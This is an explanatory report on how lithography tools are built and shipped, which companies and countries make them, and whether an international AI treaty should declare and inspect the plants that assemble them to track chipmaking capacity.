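# Declaring and monitoring lithography tool plants under an AI treaty

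## What is a lithography tool, and how is one built?

A lithography tool is a machine that forms circuit patterns on a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that is later cut into chips. An advanced chip passes through such tools dozens of times, and the processors used to train and run large AI systems need some of the finest patterns the tools can make. Chip factories, called fabs, use the tools, but technicians build and test them in separate assembly plants. ASML, a Dutch company, is the dominant builder.

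Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI by keeping count of advanced chips. If a state imports its lithography tools, sales and customs records give other states a rough idea of how many chips it could make, but those records do not exist if the state builds tools for its own fabs. Whether an AI treaty should therefore also cover the plants that assemble the tools depends partly on physical facts, such as how large the machines are and at what stage of production there is a complete machine to count.

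### Printing a circuit

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025 describes how a fab makes each one. The fab lays a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, which reacts to light. The lithography tool sends light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. The fab then develops the resist, etches away the unprotected material, sometimes fires ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A wafer can take six months to finish.

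Most of this printing happens on scanners, which move mask and wafer together under a strip of light, expose one small field and go on to the next. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the size of that smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus, and k₁ stands for everything engineers gain by tuning the optics and the process. A machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33 prints features of 13 nanometres, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. With the same k₁, an NA of 0.55 gives features of about 8 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool* gives the same figure for the newest machines.

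Smaller features let a designer fit more transistors on a chip and get more arithmetic from the same area and power, which is why AI chips depend so heavily on lithography. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern chip of the 7-nanometre class (the number names a generation of chipmaking, not a measured width). *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), their paper, puts the theoretical maximum for one modern immersion scanner at 2.4 million wafer passes a year. At that rate, a scanner doing all 80 steps alone could finish at most 30,000 wafers a year. Real fabs divide the layers among several kinds of tool and lose hours to maintenance, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that the number of machines limits the number of chips.

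### The kinds of tool

**Dry DUV** scanners use deep-ultraviolet light, typically at 248 or 193 nanometres, with air between the lens and the wafer. Air keeps the numerical aperture below 1, and in practice the best of these machines print features as small as roughly 60 nanometres in one exposure. They are also fast. *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020) gives the speed of ASML's lithography machines as more than 250 wafers an hour, which fits its DUV scanners but not its slower EUV ones. Even the most advanced chips have coarse upper wiring layers that a dry tool can print.

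**Immersion DUV** scanners use the same 193-nanometre light but keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer. The water raises the maximum aperture to about 1.35, which lets a single exposure print features just under 40 nanometres. Fedasiuk and Torres give 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the common models. A fab can print finer features by multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into two, three or four exposures. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute paper cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as 20 percent of the chips usable. The paper argues for tighter export controls, so its authors have reason to stress what the older machines can do, but SMIC did sell the 7-nanometre chips. A treaty that counted only the most advanced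 scanners would miss machines that can make AI chips.

**EUV** scanners use extreme-ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) describes the change to EUV as a drop in the smallest feature from over 30 nanometres to 13. The standard model of 2025 handles 220 wafers an hour by ASML's specification. Its larger successor, High NA EUV (for high numerical aperture), handles 175. High NA has only just entered commercial production. *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (ASML, 2026) reports that Intel now sells processors with some layers printed on it.

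**Imprint tools** press a full-size template of the pattern into a liquid layer on the wafer, harden the layer with ultraviolet light and lift the template off. They don't project the pattern, so no lens limits the resolution. Canon gives a minimum line width of 14 nanometres for the tool it announced in 2023, close to standard EUV. Imprinting is slower because the liquid needs time to fill the template, so builders run several imprint stations side by side. Because the template touches the wafer, a speck of dirt on the template can also spoil one field after another.

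**Electron-beam tools** write the pattern directly with electrons and need no mask. They can draw lines below 10 nanometres, but because they draw bit by bit, a single layer on a full wafer can take many hours or days. Chipmakers use them mostly to make the masks for scanners, and laboratories use them for prototypes. If one such tool needed a day per wafer, a state would need 6,600 of them to match one immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour. ASML also sells electron-beam machines, but these inspect wafers for defects and do not write patterns.

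### From parts to a working scanner

The best-documented machine is ASML's EUV scanner, most of which comes from outside the company. Suppliers provide about 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials, and the company counts 5,100 of them. According to Silicon Canals, the light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013, and the optical system comes from Zeiss in Germany. A factory in Wilton, Connecticut, polishes optical elements and builds other subsystems. CNBC's *Exclusive look at the creation of High NA* (2025) describes the High NA machine as four modules, which come from Connecticut, California, Germany and the Netherlands.

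Each module is a substantial machine of its own. The stage that carries the wafer in a High NA scanner accelerates at eight times the acceleration of gravity. ASML has built test stands where engineers can run a module by itself before joining it to the others. A visitor to the company's EUV factory in 2019, writing for EUV Litho, slid under a half-built mask module surrounded by vacuum pumps and saw a complete scanner running with its side panels off. The visitor also saw new buildings under construction because High NA scanners would not fit under the old ceilings.

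Engineers normally assemble the modules in Veldhoven, ASML's home town, in cleanrooms where a cubic metre of air may contain at most ten particles of a tenth of a micron and none larger. Modules that work well separately may not work well together. For example, a stronger light source gives off more heat, which can shift an optical part far enough to misalign the layers of a chip. Engineers therefore test and approve the whole machine before taking it apart for transport. DHL's *Focus on the details* calls the dismantling partial and describes how carefully the parts are protected from shocks and temperature swings on the way.

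A finished tool leaves the plant in a convoy. Intel's *EUV* gives shipping figures for a standard machine, and Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* gives them for one that Intel later moved between its own fabs. Intel also gives them for the first High NA scanner sold to a customer.

| Shipment | Aircraft | Trucks | Packing and weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV, to Oregon | Three Boeing 747s | 20 | 40 freight containers; nearly 200 tons | Intel |
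| Standard EUV, Oregon to Ireland | Four Boeing 747s | Over 35 | Pieces of up to 15 tonnes | Evertiq |
| First commercial High NA, to Oregon | Several cargo planes | 20 | Over 250 crates in 43 containers; over 150 metric tons | Intel |
| High NA, typical | Seven part-loaded 747s | or at least 25 | | CNBC |

These figures are not fully consistent. The High NA machine is bigger than the standard one (ASML staff compare it to a double-decker bus, while Intel compares the standard one to a school bus), yet its stated weight is lower, probably because the two weights cover different things. Tom's Hardware reports 350 crates for the first High NA shipment, while Intel reports 250. The figure of 250 is safer because Intel received the crates and an ASML spokesperson quoted in the Taipei Times (2024) gave the same number. By any of these figures, a new EUV scanner is hard to move discreetly.

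Engineers then assemble the machine again at the fab. The same spokesperson said that installing the first High NA system took 250 engineers and six months. The customer also has to prepare the building. Intel spent 18 months designing and constructing the space for its first EUV scanner in Ireland, which extends over four levels of the factory. Once the modules are in place, engineers align and calibrate them until the machine reaches first light, when it first exposes resist on a wafer. After further calibration, the customer accepts the machine only if it passes agreed tests.

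ASML departed from this sequence for the first commercial High NA scanner. To save time, it tested the modules separately and shipped them to Intel's fab in Oregon, where they were assembled into a complete machine for the first time. Inspectors in Veldhoven could have seen modules leave, but they would have had no finished scanner to count. If an assembly plant were defined as the site of final assembly, Intel's fab would have qualified in this one case.

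Scanners can also be moved after installation. The move to Ireland was one example, and ASML's *Customer support* page advertises a relocation service that includes planning, tooling and engineers. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, so a scanner missing from a count could go on printing chips for decades.

EUV scanners are the extreme case, and not every scanner worth counting needs several cargo planes to ship it. DUV scanners need no tin plasma and no vacuum path for the light, and they are smaller and much cheaper. CNBC reports that ASML's DUV machines cost $5 million to $90 million, compared with $220 million and up for EUV and more than $400 million for High NA.

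Imprint and electron-beam tools fit that picture even less. An imprint tool has precise stages and alignment sensors, as a scanner does, but no projection lens or giant light source. Its builder can assemble it in less space, and much of the difficulty is in making the templates, which specialists do on separate equipment. An electron-beam writer consists of an electron source, a column of magnetic and electric lenses, a vacuum chamber with a moving stage, and the electronics that feed in the pattern. A research model fits in one room, and its parts are much like those of an electron microscope. The workshop that builds it may look like any other maker of scientific instruments, which makes it harder to recognise from outside. However, a hidden electron-beam writer also matters far less, because the beam writes slowly.

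### What an AI treaty would ask of states

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states that limits or supervises AI development by tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². To verify these limits, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave production, and monitor how their owners use them. This approach relies on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which are easier to find than software. The draft also calls for export controls on chipmaking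 equipment.

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal report of what it has. A production declaration for lithography tools would list the assembly plants and what they make, hold and ship. Verification is the process the other parties use to establish whether the declaration is true, and it can draw on satellites, shipping records and instruments as well as people. An inspection is the part of verification in which officials from an inspectorate, either an international body or a team from another party, visit a site to check the declaration.

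A declaration can be incorrect, if it lists ten scanners when the plant has built twelve, or incomplete, if it reports one plant accurately but omits a second. Visits to declared plants mainly help detect incorrect declarations. To find undeclared plants, states need intelligence and often a right to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site whether or not the host state has declared it.

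No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cover the plants that build lithography tools before anyone could inspect them.

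## Who builds lithography tools for their own chip industry?

China is the main country that builds lithography tools for its own chip industry. Chinese companies have made older kinds of scanner for Chinese fabs for years, and in July 2026 two news organisations reported that one company had started making immersion DUV scanners. Most other lithography tools are exported, since ASML builds in the Netherlands and nearly all the large fabs are elsewhere. Japan's Nikon and Canon sell to both Japanese and foreign fabs. The United States has no established scanner maker, although a few start-ups there hope to supply one part of the machine or all of it.

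### Aishengna and the immersion scanners

On 27 July 2026, The Information reported in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The report cited two people familiar with the matter and did not name the company, which planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first would go to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later Reuters, citing one unnamed person, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*.

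Public corporate records show that Aishengna was established in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. They list only two shareholders, both state-owned: Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. The company has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

Reuters' source also said that Aishengna had taken in teams from two other lithography firms: Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed equipment maker SiCarrier, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading scanner maker. Corporate and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address, which supports the claim about Yuliangsheng. However, the address may be only an office, and Reuters did not identify the building where technicians assemble the machines.

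The details about the machines in the two July stories come from at most three unnamed people, and perhaps only two, since Reuters' source may also have talked to The Information. Aishengna, its shareholders, the two firms that reportedly supplied the teams and the three expected customers did not answer Reuters' questions. Dozens of later articles repeat these two stories, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how well they have been confirmed.

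Some separate support comes from the Financial Times, which reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, code-named Mount Everest. According to Tom's Hardware's August 2026 overview, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the newspaper compared the design with a scanner ASML introduced in 2008 and expected SMIC to use the machine on its production lines from 2027. The Chinese government has also claimed that China has domestic DUV machines. In September 2024 the industry ministry put two on an official list of key equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. The ministry did not name the makers and said the machines had not yet reached the market.

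Public counts of these few machines disagree. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna delivered its first five systems by 30 July, when the other reports still placed deliveries later in the year. All About Industries, citing Chinese media, reports six machines by the end of 2026 and attributes them to Yuliangsheng. Tom's Hardware mentions three more that Yuliangsheng is thought to have sent to fabs for testing by late 2025, again without confirmation. Together, these reports imply five to nine machines by the end of 2026, depending on which reports overlap. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* still treated the first delivery as unconfirmed.

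The machines' performance is also uncertain. They reportedly print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning, as SMIC already does with ASML's scanners. But nobody has published their speed or their overlay, which is how accurately a scanner places one layer on top of another. ASML's best immersion scanner has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres. The first Chinese units are meant for validation on production lines, where engineers test whether a machine stays accurate over thousands of wafers. After the reports, analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a few tools is much easier than making tools fit for high-volume production.

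TrendForce (2026), relaying The Information's account, reports that Chinese suppliers make most of the machine's parts and that some critical ones still come from Japan. Delays at the Chinese suppliers, not the Japanese ones, slowed production in 2026. For now, Japanese customs and sales records for the imported parts could give other governments a rough check on Aishengna's output. That check will weaken if the company replaces those parts, which is the stated aim of China's policy, and it would fail if buyers went through intermediaries.

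### SMEE and the dry scanners

SMEE, founded in 2002, is much easier to see. It exhibits at trade fairs, bids for public contracts and makes claims about its output, though it does not publish how many machines it makes each year. In November 2026 it brought a model of its latest dry scanner platform to an import fair in Shanghai. The platform can use krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers at 248 nanometres or older i-line lamps at 365 nanometres, which are not deep ultraviolet.

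*China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports SMEE's claims that several units have run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory makers, have together processed more than 10 million wafers, and are available more than 92 percent of the time. The company also claims independent control of all core systems, including lenses and stages.

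Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures, and the wafer total is not enough to determine the number of machines. Five scanners running at 250 wafers an hour for 92 percent of a year would expose about 10 million wafers, but slower machines could reach the same total over several years. If SMEE counts each finished wafer once, even though it passes through the tools more than once, the fleet must be larger.

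Outside evidence suggests that SMEE makes dry scanners in some quantity, but few advanced ones. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts SMEE's share of the world market for i-line tools, its strongest line, at only 4 percent. As of May 2025, SMEE's most advanced machine in regular production was a dry scanner for 90-nanometre-class chips. In December 2025 it won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nanometres, which Tom's Hardware considers a fair guide to what the company can reliably build. SMEE announced an immersion scanner in 2023, but no fab seems to have used it, and a state-media outlet deleted a report of its success soon after publication.

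Demand for Chinese tools will probably grow whether or not the tools improve. Chinese suppliers accounted for 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025 but only 18 percent of their lithography purchases, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

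The list of firms is also growing. SiCarrier showed about 30 etching, deposition, measurement and testing tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, and CSIS describes it as reportedly developing lithography machines for 28-nanometre chips. Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, has started work on lithography for the first time. A list of company names would be an unreliable basis for a treaty, because staff move between Yuliangsheng, SMEE and Aishengna and the ties between firms can be unclear. Tom's Hardware describes Aishengna as a unit or affiliate of SMEE, while the corporate records that Reuters cites list no SMEE shareholding.

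### The EUV project in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reports that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's scanners. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and takes up many times the space of an ASML machine. It generates EUV light but had not produced working chips by the time of the report. Reuters relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project.

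Those people also described the secrecy. One former ASML engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues, who also had aliases, and he had to address them by those names. Nobody outside was allowed to know what the team was building or that its members were there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, keeps its teams apart so that they do not know what the others are working on. Its semiconductor teams often sleep on site during the working week, and employees with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones.

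The team salvages components for the prototype from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Reuters' sources also mentioned export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters that it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each person's desk.

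Reuters checked some of the surrounding details against documents. Patent filings show that a team led by Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, filed eight EUV light-source patents in 18 months. Auction listings offered older ASML equipment in China as late as October 2025, and an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. So even a secret project had partners who left public traces. The claims about the machine's existence, its condition and the false identities still rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

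Specialists disputed the word "prototype" at once. Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, an editorial in a Dutch trade magazine, considered it generous for a machine that had only emitted EUV light. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* had already objected to an earlier Chinese claim on the same grounds, that a light source is only one part of a lithography tool. One person did tell Reuters that the Changchun institute had connected the light to the prototype's optical system, although the optics still needed a lot of work. That is weak evidence for a scanner, and Tom's Hardware concluded in September 2026 that China did not look close to assembling even a prototype.

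A separate worry is that China has obtained one of ASML's own EUV machines. PhoneArena's *US is worried that China got its hands on advanced chipmaking tool*, from June 2026, quotes ASML denying that it ever shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. This doesn't rule out resale by someone else, though no public evidence establishes that this happened.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair there. English-language reports call the company Landau Flint or Langdao Silex. It was founded in 2024, based on research at Tsinghua University, and SMIC's investment arm is among its backers. According to ixbt.com, a Russian technology site that reviewed the company's published specifications, the source delivers more than 15 watts and can run for over 100 hours. The company claims that 90 percent of the source is Chinese and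 that engineers can already use it for exposure tests.

These are the maker's own numbers. ASML's production sources deliver around 600 watts, 40 times as much as the 15-watt source, and a group in Harbin has reportedly reached about 100 watts by a different method. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives three to five years until mass production, or 2029 to 2031. Somebody would still have to supply the mirrors, the stages and the rest of the scanner.

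### ASML, Nikon and Canon

Chinese output is still tiny next to ASML's. Aishengna plans to make five immersion scanners in 2026, less than 4 percent of the roughly 130 that ASML sells each year. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian report, adds that ASML plans to raise immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent in 2028. If ASML fills that capacity, it will make about 170 machines in 2027, against Aishengna's planned 20. ASML is also the only company that sells EUV scanners, at close to 50 a year.

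ASML's sales figures are far more reliable than the Chinese ones, because ASML is a listed company that reports unit sales by type of machine, and its customers abroad have their own import records. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs now make all their advanced chips with ASML scanners. A treaty that counted imports would therefore cover most of China's present capacity, but it would miss whatever Chinese tool plants add from now on.

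Nikon assembles scanners at Kumagaya, north-west of Tokyo. It sells a few dozen machines a year, of which only a handful use immersion. Tom's Hardware estimates that ASML has 98.7 percent of immersion sales, which would leave about two machines a year for all other makers if the share refers to units. Canon makes roughly 200 optical lithography tools a year, all of them dry, and opened a new plant for them in Utsunomiya in 2025. Both companies are listed and report their sales. But a scanner that goes from Kumagaya to a Japanese fab crosses no border, so other governments depend on company accounts and Japan's own records for information about such machines.

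### Makers of other tools

Canon is also the best-known maker of imprint tools for chips. In China, Prinano in Hangzhou and Shenzhen Litra work on the same technology. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese start-up claimed it could mass-produce optical chips, which carry signals as light, by imprint and without DUV scanners. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes a debate about whether the method can deliver sufficient volume and yield, and whether it is much use for other chips. Optical chips are much easier to imprint than AI processors, which have dozens of closely aligned layers. In Europe, EV Group in Austria and SUSS in Germany sell imprint equipment, mostly for optical parts and sensors.

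Electron-beam tools are made in more countries. JEOL and NuFlare make them in Japan, Raith and Vistec in Germany, IMS Nanofabrication in Austria, and Multibeam in California. A team at Zhejiang University presented a Chinese tool in 2025. Several of these firms mainly serve mask makers or laboratories, and few unit counts are public.

Two young American firms are trying something more ambitious. xLight wants to replace the tin-droplet light source of EUV scanners with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets. It plans to put the accelerator in an underground vault and send beams up into the fab to supply standard and High NA scanners, which would still have to come from ASML. Its roadmap starts with a prototype and runs to 2030.

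Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced an X-ray lithography tool in October 2025 and intends to use its machines in its own fabs instead of selling them. It has not shown that it can make chips in volume. If it succeeded, the United States would have a toolmaker with no sales records, and the problem such toolmakers pose for a treaty would no longer be mainly in China.

### Forecasts of Chinese output

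In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, expected China to reach commercial-scale immersion DUV only in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats that forecast as outdated because of the news from Shanghai a month later. This goes too far, because five machines awaiting validation are not commercial production. A forecaster could have expected those machines and still predicted commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Twenty working machines in 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with the forecast.

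Other forecasts made in 2026 are just as far apart. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said in September that China would have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030. The Tom's Hardware report on his remark called widespread production use of Chinese immersion scanners unlikely before 2028 or 2029, and parity with ASML's current immersion machines highly unlikely by 2030. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), an earlier article on the same site, gives 2038 for the first viable domestic scanner capable of making 7-nanometre chips. For EUV, Reuters' sources said the government's target for working chips was 2028, but thought 2030 more realistic.

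The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Huang was talking about having the tools, the AI Futures Project about making them at commercial scale, and James about a particular class of chip. The earlier dates deserve more weight for a treaty, because a government that wanted AI chips badly enough could use slow scanners with poor yields long before they made commercial sense. Under the reported plans, Aishengna would have built about 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027.

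| Maker | Country | Tool type | Yearly units | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aishengna | China | Immersion DUV | About 5 in 2026; about 20 planned for 2027 | Weak on output (unnamed sources); good on ownership (corporate records) |
| Yuliangsheng | China | Immersion DUV test machines | 3 in total by late 2025 | Weak: unconfirmed press reports |
| SMEE | China | Dry DUV and i-line | Unknown | Fair: company claims, a public contract, market estimates |
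| SiCarrier | China | 28-nanometre tool in development | None known | Weak: press reports |
| Shenzhen EUV project | China | EUV prototype | One prototype; no working chips | Weak: unnamed sources, some supporting documents |
| Landau Flint | China | EUV light source only | No series production | Fair: public exhibit, unverified specifications |
| ASML | Netherlands | Dry DUV, immersion DUV, EUV | About 130 immersion and 50 EUV, plus dry | Strong: company accounts, foreign import records |
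| Nikon | Japan | Dry and immersion DUV, i-line | A few dozen | Strong: company accounts |
| Canon | Japan | Dry DUV, i-line, imprint | Roughly 200 optical; imprint unknown | Strong for optical tools; weak for imprint |
| Prinano, Shenzhen Litra | China | Imprint | Unknown | Weak: company claims |
| JEOL, NuFlare, Raith, Vistec, IMS, Multibeam | Japan, Germany, Austria, United States | Electron-beam | Unknown | Fair: known products, few unit counts |
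| xLight | United States | EUV light source only | None yet | Fair: company plans |
| Substrate | United States | X-ray | None yet | Weak: company claims |

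## Why watch the plants as well as the chip fabs?

Inspectors at a chip fab can count the lithography tools inside it, but they cannot tell from that count whether the state has built another tool and installed it elsewhere. To check, they need to know how many tools the state has made, and the most direct way to find out is to count them at the assembly plant.

The argument for doing so has five steps:

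1. To make AI chips in secret, a state needs lithography tools that other states are not watching.
2. Other states can count imported tools from the seller's records.
3. They have no such records for tools that a state builds for itself.
4. Few plants assemble tools capable of making AI chips, so an inspectorate could cover them.
5. Counting tools as they leave these plants would therefore expose missing tools that fab inspections would overlook.

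### Does the argument hold?

New AI chips require lithography, so a secret fab needs tools, but a state can also get secret chips from known tools. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes four routes: a state could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they make, add undeclared machines to a declared fab, build an undeclared fab, or divert finished chips from a data centre, a warehouse or a lorry. Counting new tools helps against undeclared machines and undeclared fabs, but not against diverted chips or under-reported output. For under-reported output, Baker suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply.

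Counting Chinese lithography tools would also miss stockpiles of imported chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, most of the roughly 800,000 AI accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 contained chips from wafers that TSMC had made and China had imported before US sanctions took effect.

Imported tools are easier to track, even after they are sold. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this at the Chinese fab, so it regularly learns where many of its machines are. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end that servicing. Its sponsors want to slow Chinese chipmaking, but the bill would also deprive ASML of this information.

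Scanners are harder to trace if a company buys components through several countries and assembles them at home. The American Enterprise Institute paper treats this as a real risk, though much harder than buying a complete machine. Customs officers might see lenses, stages and lasers cross the border, but they could not tell how many scanners were built without knowing what happened at the assembly plant.

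Tools built domestically leave some records, such as contracts, invoices and tax filings, but the host state and its companies control all of them, and a state that planned to cheat could falsify them. If one company builds tools for its own fabs, there may not even be an invoice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local chip manufacture as a way to get around the analysis of customs data, and local toolmaking gets around it in the same way.

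Few plants assemble EUV and immersion scanners, because only a handful of companies make them. Fabs are more numerous. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern ones. He says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out 2,900 field inspections a year. Monitoring a handful of scanner plants would be a small task compared with that, even with inspectors living nearby. More companies make imprint and electron-beam tools, so covering all of them would be less practical. Counting tools at declared plants would also miss any built at a secret plant.

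The benefit of the count comes from comparing it with what inspectors find in the fabs:

tools expected = tools at the start + built + imported − exported − scrapped

Suppose a state has 300 immersion scanners when a treaty begins, builds 20 more, and imports, exports and scraps none. Inspectors should then find 320. If they find 317, three are missing and the state has to explain where they went. Without a count at the plant, the state could declare that it had built 17 scanners and show inspectors 317, and the figures would match. But the method depends on an accurate starting figure. If the state hides ten old scanners before the first inventory, no later count at the plant will reveal them.

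### The EUV machine that may be in China

A dispute in June 2026 shows why inspectors might need to know a tool's origin as well as its location. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told ASML's leaders over several meetings that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied shipping one there and said that a 180-ton machine would be hard to move secretly.

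Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* adds that the Commerce Department did not comment on whether it had evidence, and that it was unclear what further information could settle the matter. ASML can show where it sent its machines, but proving that there are no EUV machines in China is much harder.

If inspectors found a working EUV scanner in a Chinese fab, it might be a complete ASML machine that a previous owner had resold. Engineers might also have rebuilt it from salvaged and second-hand parts, as Reuters' sources described at the Shenzhen laboratory, or a Chinese plant might have made it. A resold machine would suggest a leak among ASML's customers, so inspectors should check those customers' other machines. A Chinese-made scanner would be more worrying, because the plant that built it could build more.

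Inspectors could use ASML's records to help identify a resold machine by its serial numbers. They would need records from the Chinese plant to identify a Chinese-made machine with the same confidence. China could also use those records to defend itself against a false accusation, if other states believed they were complete.

### What existing proposals cover

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips, data centres and fabs, but Baker goes further up the supply chain. He imagines an agreement under which states report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip and each machine used to make them. Inspectors would check these reports and monitor purchases at certain sites that supply the fabs. He also tentatively suggests video cameras and portal monitoring (a permanent watch on a plant's exits and perimeter), focused on highly centralised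 suppliers.

That focus fits ASML better than a small new toolmaker such as Aishengna. But foreign customers' records already confirm ASML's sales, so a camera is more useful at the smaller company.

Baker would also have inspectors at fab entrances look for incoming machines and components. This could catch an undeclared scanner entering a declared fab, but not one going to a secret fab. He relies on satellites and other intelligence, challenge inspections, and monitoring of suppliers' sales to find secret fabs. If the supplier and the secret fab belong to the same state, the sales records are only convincing if someone has also counted what the supplier made. Baker offers the scheme as an illustration of what inspectors could do with methods borrowed from nuclear arms control, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

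Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, which include inspections of data centres, chip fabs and AI developers but not of toolmakers. At a fab, inspectors would use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could produce. This is a sensible method, but it gives a limit for one fab, not the whole country. Wasil and colleagues recognise that a state might conceal other manufacturing capacity.

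The approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to find AI chips at some initial point, for example by monitoring fabs, and then track them with cameras or secure hardware on the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Their outline starts the tracking at the fab, but the same reasoning supports starting one step earlier, at the lithography tool plants, since fewer companies make advanced scanners than make chips.

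Another idea is to leave the job to the seller. In an opinion piece for the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed that only organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely should be able to buy ASML's most advanced scanners. They were thinking mainly of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026) shares their concerns but replies in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI. A seller's conditions also can't restrict a buyer that learns to build its own tools.

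### The gap in the draft agreement

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers toolmaking in more detail, mainly in Article VI. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body monitor AI chip production and its "key inputs", partly to prevent unmonitored supply chains. That could easily include scanner plants. However, the article starts monitoring at fabrication, then lists memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. The commentary gives EUV machines as an example of a key input but does not explain how anyone would monitor the plants that make them. The annexes that would define which facilities and hardware the article covers have not yet been written.

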